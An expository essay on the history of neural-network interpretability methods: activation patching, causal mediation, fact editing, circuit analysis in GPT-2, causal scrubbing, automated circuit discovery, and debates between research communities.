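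According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because individual neurons can be understandable even if nobody has yet worked out how they fit together.

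A more specific objection concerns the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation matters most when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. This objection should be taken seriously because BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different clear meaning in each of three text collections. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

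## 2020 to 2023: intervention becomes the standard of proof

By 2020, experiments with probes had shown that a network can contain information it does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues later built a tiny network in which this is easy to see. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the network adds three numbers x, y and z, and has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x + y

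h₂ = x + y + z

h₃ = z

output = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

h₁ has an output weight of zero, so changing its value doesn't affect the network's output. A probe can still read x + y perfectly from h₁, but this doesn't show that the network first adds x and y and then adds z.

To test whether a large language model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change an activation and see what happens to the output, as Elazar and colleagues did when they deleted grammatical information from BERT. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed more precise interventions, which became the expected evidence for a claim about a model's internal computations. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that networks suit such experiments well. A researcher can run the same model on the same sentence with and without a change, whereas a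 doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

### Activation patching

The basic technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs:

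1. Run the model on the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If k is the patched activation and F measures how strongly the model favours "Paris", the effect is

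Δ(k) = F(target run with k from the source run) − F(target run)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1% in the second run and 61% in the third, then Δ(k) = 0.60, so this activation carries much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position to locate that information.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can identify. Both of these prompts ask for a city, so any component that makes the model answer with a city does the same thing in both runs, and patching it has no effect. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching F from probabilities to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities, can also change which components seem most important.

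### Gender in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues were among the first to use this kind of experiment on language models. They borrowed causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug might improve a patient's health directly, but it might also cause headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. The aspirin, which has its own effect on the patient's health, is then a mediator. In the experiments by Vig and colleagues, the mediator was a neuron or an attention head in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

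They measured the ratio y = P(he)/P(she). After "The nurse said that", the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", y rose to about 13.1. The total effect of the change was

13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Two further runs separate the part of the effect that passes through z from the part that does not:

indirect effect = y("nurse", with z from the "man" run)/y("nurse") − 1

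direct effect = y("man", with z from the "nurse" run)/y("nurse") − 1

Vig and colleagues also ran the experiment on a randomly initialized model, the kind of control that guided backpropagation had failed. The average total effect was 0.12 in that model and 112.28 in the trained model of the same size, so the effect comes from training.

The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". Patching just 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the total partly because the increases and decreases from the other 134 cancel out.

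The measure also doesn't separate bias from ordinary grammar. Even in an unbiased model, where the ratio for "nurse" would be 1, changing the word to "man" should raise the ratio. A neuron with a large indirect effect therefore carries information about gender, but it is not necessarily a source of bias.

### Predicting the new answer

A large effect shows that an activation matters, but leaves open what it represents. Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which requires a complete algorithm as the hypothesis. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but sets L to its value from the source input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives

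(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

If L held only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network did not use L, as the first example did not use h₁, the output would stay at 6. If the network and the algorithm produce the same output for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

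Large networks rarely agree with a simple algorithm every time. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) therefore uses a graded score, interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output)/(all swaps tested)

This score can mislead if most swaps should leave the answer unchanged, because a location the network ignores will then score well. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues deliberately included swaps that should change the answer.

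Those experiments used logic puzzles in which the model had to judge, for example, whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". After training, BERT answered 88.5% of the test puzzles correctly, and a BiLSTM answered 46.3%. The researchers hypothesized that BERT works out how matching phrases, such as the two object phrases, relate to each other, and then uses that relation to reach its answer. For each phrase and each candidate location, they tried swaps between all million ordered pairs of 1,000 puzzles, then looked for the largest group of puzzles in which every swap between members gave the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicted.

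The researchers found sizeable groups in BERT for almost every phrase, and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. The algorithm therefore describes part of BERT's behaviour, but only on puzzles they selected after seeing which swaps worked. They also kept the best of many locations, which makes it more likely that some of the agreement is due to luck.

The comparison with probes is more decisive. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after subtracting the score on a control task, but interventions showed that the relation affected the answer at only a few locations.

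### Causal tracing and the location of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". Instead of using a second prompt, the researchers added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored one clean activation at a time. If o is the correct answer,

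total effect = P(o in the clean run) − P(o in the corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(o after restoring one activation) − P(o in the corrupted run)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP layer's contribution at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for an attention layer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt.

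They tested the proposal by editing facts. Their method, ROME, treats the weights W of one MLP layer as a memory. If the vector k identifies the subject, Wk is what the layer recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris", then makes a small change to the weights so that

Ŵk = v

with as little disturbance as possible to what the layer recalls for other subjects. The researchers tried this on 7,500 false statements. In nearly every case, the edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and it also did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the weights on the new statement, reduced this figure to 40.4%.

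The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the location causal tracing had identified. A wrong theory could easily have failed this test. But Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. The evidence doesn't go that far, because changing one layer could override a fact stored elsewhere.

### The indirect-object circuit

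Causal tracing points to a region of a model, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain one behaviour from input to output. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

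A simple algorithm can do the task: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. To find out whether the model does something similar, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, which changes everything that depends on a head, path patching changes only what one chosen part of the model receives from that head. The researchers could therefore tell which heads affect the output directly and which act through other heads. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names, in which no answer is correct.

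They found 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
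| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The researchers checked several of these labels separately. The three name movers, for example, copied the name they attended to in over 95% of tests, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads is weaker because the team ran out of time for some checks. They also left the MLP layers unexplained.

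The team removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The averages keep the information that a name comes next but not which name. Unexpectedly, the circuit's score fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying.

Wang and colleagues suspected that models compensate for a missing head because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spares to develop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found such compensation across the whole range of text that models train on, although it was noisy and incomplete. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that rescales activations, which adjusts automatically when a head's output is removed. So compensation does not always mean that the model has a spare head.

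### Two redundant heads

A model with two redundant heads, A and B, shows why this matters. Suppose that the model also has an idle head, D, and that it gets the answer right if either A or B is working:

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Patching in the other direction gives a different answer, because restoring either head after both have been corrupted brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both heads, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect.

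Suppose someone proposes a circuit containing only A. With everything else removed, A scores 1, the same as the full model. But the explanation is wrong, because it implies that removing A would stop the behaviour, when B would still produce it.

Wang and colleagues therefore used three criteria. M is the full model, C is the proposed circuit, and F is the average score when only the listed parts are active. K is a set of heads to remove, and C∖K is the circuit without those heads.

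- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work, since it compares only the final scores of the circuit and the model. A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike when the same heads are disabled in both. It is minimal if every head in it matters in at least one situation.

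| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Lowest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second passes all three tests. The first fails completeness when K = {A}, because removing A drops the circuit's score to 0 while the model, which still has B, scores 1. The third fails minimality because removing D never changes the score. The second passes minimality because K can include the other redundant head, and once B is removed, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0.

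For the real circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Every head also passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the original score.

Completeness was the hardest test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both the circuit and the model, the gap between their scores was small. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap rose as high as 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score. Something outside the circuit can evidently do much of the task when certain heads are missing. The team reported this failure but could not explain it, because the sets usually mixed heads from several groups.

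They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, heads they knew to be involved. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it over the more complete circuit. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads revealed that it was incomplete.

The explanation also suggested a way to fool the model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the correct name, Mary, should cause errors. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge, however, that someone could have found the trick without knowing the circuit.

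### Causal scrubbing

These three criteria test which heads belong to a circuit, but not directly what each head is supposed to represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from the same year, proposed a general test for both. A hypothesis about a model implies that many of the model's activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps all of them at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

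Suppose that a model reads three numbers and must say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and a later component combines the results. For the input (5, 6, 7), the rule works as follows:

- A's activation can come from any input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
- B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3.
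- The activation of any component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can come from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing works back from the output to the input, repeatedly replacing activations with others chosen at random from those the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. If the hypothesis is right, performance should barely change. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the hypothesis usually predicts a particular new answer.

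The team tried the method on a published explanation of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "Durs", which is "ley", and copies it.

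An attention head uses three kinds of vector. A query from the current token describes what to look for, a key from each earlier token says what is there, and a value holds the content to copy. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of each one in a small model with two attention layers. The model's loss on suitable text was 0.160, and replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from other text raised it to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this difference that the scrubbed model recovers:

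recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing)/(0.213 − 0.160)

| Part of the account tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Values | 90% |
| Keys | 79% |
| Queries | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The standard account was therefore missing a good deal. The queries and keys also depended on other nearby tokens and on several other heads in the first layer. After the researchers added these dependencies, the hypothesis recovered 86%. The test improved the explanation but also made it much less tidy.

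Variengien then applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object circuit. One version of the hypothesis preserved 50% of the logit difference and a more specific version preserved 22%, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. The results varied greatly between sentences. Part of the drop comes from the stricter method, which controls individual paths between heads and replaces activations with samples instead of averages. Variengien thought the circuit was still one of the best small descriptions of the behaviour, but that many other paths mattered too.

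It was unclear how high a score should be. A member of the Redwood team later regretted assuming they understood the percentages, and wrote that they did not know whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was mostly correct or basically wrong.

A high score can also be misleading. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component represents. Redwood Research points out that a hypothesis can get too high a score by leaving out parts that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. This may help explain why the simpler indirect-object circuit came so close to the full model's score.

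Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later wrote that these disappointing results led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris suspected that few others adopted the test because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluations.

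### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the usual procedure in three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or neurons. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every connection that does not matter. Their program, ACDC, automates the third step.

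ACDC starts with the whole model G and works backwards from the output. At each connection e, it replaces the signal with one from a corrupted prompt. If H is what remains of the model so far, the program deletes the connection permanently when

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the smaller model's predictions are from the full model's. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

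One test of ACDC, a program for finding circuits, used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described. This is strong evidence that the program can reproduce expert work on a familiar problem, but weaker evidence that the circuit is correct, because the hand-made circuit used for comparison may itself contain mistakes.

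The two redundant heads also reveal a weakness in the procedure. If ACDC considers A first, it deletes A because removing it changes nothing, then keeps B because removing B would now destroy the behaviour. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. Either way, the result is faithful but incomplete. Conmy and colleagues report one real case in which the search order affected their results. Lan and colleagues cite a more general argument from 2025 that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well.

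### Interventions and the older tests

A heatmap gives each part of the input or network a single score, which can hide what the part does. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds four numbers. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one hidden neuron holds 3 + 4 = 7, another holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients correctly scores each neuron's contribution as 7, but the scores don't show that the neurons add different pairs of numbers.

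An interchange intervention distinguishes them. With (1, 1, 5, 2) as the source input, the first neuron's value is 2, so patching it in changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9. The second neuron's value is still 7, so patching it in leaves the output at 14. The experiment shows which inputs each neuron combines and how much it contributes.

In other ways, the new methods resemble the perturbation tests of the saliency era. Zeiler and Fergus were already intervening when they slid a grey square across a photograph, though only on the input. Pixel flipping destroys the pixels identified as important, whereas the test of a circuit's faithfulness destroys everything outside the circuit. Redundancy had also been a problem for remove-and-retrain, and the completeness criterion tests for it directly.

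Intervening on activations also revived a concern about pixel flipping, that it tests a model on unnatural inputs. Redwood Research argues that setting activations to zero, or adding noise as causal tracing does, puts a model into states that real inputs would not produce. Activations taken from real inputs are individually more natural, but combining them may still produce an unnatural state. In one of Redwood's experiments, on a model that checks whether parentheses balance, a single scrubbed run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs.

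There is also no single correct value to replace an activation with, just as there was no single correct baseline for integrated gradients. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers that other researchers had built to run known programs. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Wang and colleagues had rejected using zeros for GPT-2 because it gave noisy results.

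## Two research communities and what passed between them

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups who studied language models with similar methods but often did not read each other's work. In one example, the researcher Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to the paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts. Vig and colleagues, and Geiger and colleagues, had used the technique two years before that paper appeared. The separation could also have left one group unaware of a control that the other had learned to use.

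### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using the word "mechanistic" in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts, even one that finds only correlations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word describes the researchers, who belong to the community that grew out of the Distill circuits work and AI safety.
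- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research.

Elazar and colleagues looked for causes inside BERT by deleting grammatical information from it and measuring how much worse it performed, but they belonged to the older academic community. A safety researcher who lists the inputs that most activate a feature, without changing the feature, is doing mechanistic work in every sense except the narrow technical one. Readers who understand "mechanistic" in the technical sense will expect an experiment that changes the model, but a paper described as mechanistic may not contain one.

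Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early mechanistic work would not meet it. The standard account of induction heads, for example, leaves out how the model recognizes a repeating pattern.

### How the communities formed

The older community is part of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Its members were publishing analyses of grammar in neural networks by 2016, held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and had an interpretability track at ACL, the field's main conference, by 2020. They studied attention weights, probes and single neurons, and argued about how to test each one. Some early probing methods had appeared to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones, which helps explain the community's interest in controls.

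Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the Distill work of 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to separate circuits from saliency maps, which were facing growing criticism. The distinction mattered in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method, but much less in NLP, where researchers had only occasionally borrowed them. When members of the Distill group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, their goals and methods continued those of an existing field. Some of their findings were new, however. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads cooperate.

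Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they feared that language models could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Popular guides for beginners often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after the main disputes over attention and probes. Many academics, in turn, did not know that the newer community existed. ACL's rules on sharing papers before review also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there until ACL changed the rules.

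The two groups clashed when mechanistic papers began appearing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and most of the complaints they quote are social media posts. The posts are good evidence that researchers were irritated, but weaker evidence that anyone reached a false conclusion. Only some of the complaints concern missing baselines, which can make a result look stronger than it is. Others concern missing citations, which deprive earlier researchers of credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with using interventions to check its claims about attention heads more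 often than earlier researchers had.

### Warnings in 2022 and 2023

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the internals of neural networks, and judged interpretability research "largely unproductive". They cited the sanity checks for saliency maps as evidence that plausible explanations often fail simple tests. They also warned that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information it detects, and pointed to work on controls for probes. They posted the survey on the Alignment Forum too, which made both lessons available to the newer community that read and published there.

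They thought one widespread mistake was to treat a hypothesis as a conclusion. If a synthesized image for a neuron looks like a dog, that suggests the neuron detects dogs. A better test is to check whether the neuron responds more to images with dogs than to images without them. They thought the best test was to do something useful with the explanation, such as making a predictable change to the model's behaviour or finding a flaw that someone has planted in it.

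Räuker and colleagues also objected to cherry-picking. A method that explains one neuron in ten can look as good as one that explains nine in ten if researchers publish only their successes. They therefore wanted researchers to test methods on neurons and tasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make the method fail. They also asked for repeated trials and comparisons with random baselines and simpler methods.

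Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, took the argument further in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper proposed judging an interpretation by whether an engineer could do anything useful with it. To avoid choosing convenient examples, he searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability", and found four, none of which passed the test. One paper presented maps of important image regions and called them "obviously" better than those of other methods, citing pictures as evidence. Another used numerical scores and a random baseline, but did not compare its method with similar earlier ones.

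The search was a fair way to choose papers, but four is a very small sample, and one of them was about a logical language for describing models, with experiments only on decision trees. The sample does show that judging maps by eye was still used in work at a major conference three years after the sanity checks. None of the papers was about circuits, so they are not evidence about mechanistic interpretability, which Casper criticized separately.

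There, Casper made four main criticisms:

1. **Cherry-picking.** *Zoom In* presented selected circuits without allowing for how many others the researchers could have chosen. The best-known feature visualizations were also much clearer than typical ones.
2. **Toy models and tasks.** Researchers usually studied small networks, or tasks so simple that a person could guess the algorithm in advance.
3. **Lack of scalability.** Even these simple problems took experts a great deal of work by hand, and the approach had not scaled to harder ones.
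4. **Little practical use.** Mechanistic research had not produced tools that could compete with other methods on real engineering problems, and researchers often judged their results by intuition or by weak proxy measures. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, had claimed that a new kind of network was more interpretable because people could more easily think of a hypothesis about what its neurons did. That measures how readily people form an explanation, which may still be wrong. Casper admitted to having relied on proxies in earlier work too.

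The complaint about toy tasks applies to the indirect-object task, since its rule, "output the name that appears only once", is easy to guess. But easy tasks are useful for research because they allow clear hypotheses, which are easier to prove wrong.

Casper also raised a problem with isolating circuits. Other researchers had deleted some of the weights in a random network, without changing the rest, and obtained a smaller network that could perform a task. A subnetwork that does a task by itself may therefore not be what does the task inside the full network, which is another reason not to rely on a circuit's faithfulness score alone.

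Casper approved of some of the mechanistic work. In Casper's view, the study of curve detectors left little room for plausible doubt, and Wang and colleagues had used good ablation tests on the indirect-object circuit.

Another criticism was that the safety community had renamed old problems. Since at least 2012, other researchers had studied "entangled" representations, in which several properties share the same neurons. Casper argued that much of the work on polysemantic neurons and superposition covered the same ground. *Zoom In* partly supports this criticism. Olah and colleagues wrote that separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons was essentially the problem studied in the literature on entangled representations, but none of their 44 references is to a paper from that literature. Casper acknowledged that a later paper from the group discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

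Some readers replied that describing an old idea in a new way can be productive. Casper agreed, but thought that in this case it had caused "generational confusion and insularity".

### The case for exploring before measuring

Olah and colleagues had expected some of this criticism. In 2020 they acknowledged that interpretability researchers worried their work was too qualitative to count as science. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative. Microscopes had attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. They argued that interpretability was at a similarly early stage, and that researchers did not yet agree even on what to study.

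Olah and Jermyn made a fuller case against demanding numbers too soon in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2024. A single number leaves out most of the data behind it. The four sets of points in Anscombe's quartet, for example, have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different on a graph. Olah and Jermyn complain that some researchers define a metric, assume it tracks the property they care about, and then measure it very carefully. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science" because the careful measurement is wasted if the metric tracks something else.

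Their best example is their own mistake. They had tested a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained, and the summary statistics looked promising. When they examined the features, they realized that the statistics were misleading. This reversed the pattern of the saliency-map era, when measurement had exposed errors that inspection missed.

They also argue that numbers are most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy could have compared every available theory and still been wrong, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics.

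Olah and Jermyn judge whether a qualitative result is real by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise that could not have come from the measuring instrument or anything else outside the network. The weights between curve detectors are one of their examples. This test generalizes the lesson of the randomization experiments. Some saliency maps fail it because their striking structure may come from the photograph.

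The rule also gives them an answer to the charge of cherry-picking. Hooke's cells would have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first and left them out of his book. This is a good defence of a claim that something exists, but not of a claim about what is typical. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had claimed that neurons, or sometimes other directions, are typically understandable. They based this on thousands of hours of studying neurons, but readers would need a random sample to check it.

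It can also be hard to rule out every other source of a pattern just by looking. The sentences that most strongly activated BERT's neurons shared real patterns, but researchers had to compare the neurons with random directions to see that these patterns weren't evidence that the neurons were special.

Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can easily fool themselves with qualitative work, and that quantitative and qualitative work often complement each other. Casper accepts that exploration is necessary. They disagree mainly about how long a field can explore before its methods have to compete with others. By 2023, Casper thought that about six years of circuits research had produced no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools.

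### What the early papers cited and used

The reference list of *Zoom In* is partial evidence of whether the founders of mechanistic interpretability missed earlier lessons. Olah and colleagues cited the original saliency map paper by Simonyan and colleagues, the doubts Morcos and colleagues raised about selective neurons, and a critical study of the sentiment neuron. They did not cite the randomization tests, the input-shift test, or the control tasks for probes, although all three had already been published.

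They may still have known about the tests. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the randomization paper, saying that interpretability did not "even have the right definitions", and they cited a different paper by Kindermans, lead author of the input-shift study. If Olah named the field to set it apart from saliency maps, criticism of those maps had already influenced the research. The control tasks were less relevant because the essay's evidence did not depend on probes.

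"Zoom In" gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, but none of them compares the trained network with a random one. This matters little for the curve detectors, because nobody could read a curve-detecting algorithm from random weights, but it matters more for the paper's many labels that rest only on synthesized images and the examples that most activate a neuron.

Olah and colleagues looked to neuroscience for methods. Three of their seven arguments for the existence of curve detectors (dataset examples, drawn curves and tuning curves) are classic techniques from research on animal vision. They thanked neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work".

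Early papers on activation patching did use controls familiar to the older community. Vig and colleagues, including Belinkov, used a randomly initialized model, and Geiger and colleagues used a control task for their probes. Wang and colleagues relied on comparisons within the trained model, with average heads and random sets of heads. Such comparisons guard against some of the same mistakes, but they don't show what the method would find in an untrained model.

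The two groups have since had more contact. BlackBoxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and mechanistic workshops now often include speakers from the older community. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organized. Potts wrote that it was an "awkward time" for the field, because its successes were multiplying while many outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive.

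## 2023 to 2026: what interventions leave undecided

By 2023, researchers generally expected a claim about a model's internals to be supported by an intervention. But the size of an effect depends on how the researcher intervenes, and an intervention can have an effect through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Even a reliable effect may fit several incompatible explanations. Much of the evidence for these problems comes from fact recall in GPT-2 XL and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the same examples that had made interventions the standard.

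### Corruptions and scores

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of hiding the subject of a fact: adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, and swapping in a similar subject. They used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, which supported the original account of where the model recalls facts, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped subjects. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, to 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

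Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanisms as well as hiding information. In the indirect-object task, the name-mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, the heads gave the two names similar shares of attention, 26% and 21%. When they swapped the name instead, the heads attended as usual, but to the other name. They therefore recommend swapping where possible, though they do not claim that results from noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak.

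The choice of score also affects which heads the search finds. After one kind of swap, the model gave the correct name a probability of only 3%, so restoring a head that works against that name could lower its probability by at most 3 percentage points. With this score, the search missed one of the two negative name movers. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed both. The choice of word to corrupt mattered even more. The search missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was corrupted, but found all three with almost every technique when "Mary" and the first "John" were corrupted.

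### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar problems in the scores for whole circuits. They listed six choices researchers make when ablating part of a model, including whether to remove components or connections, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same choices.

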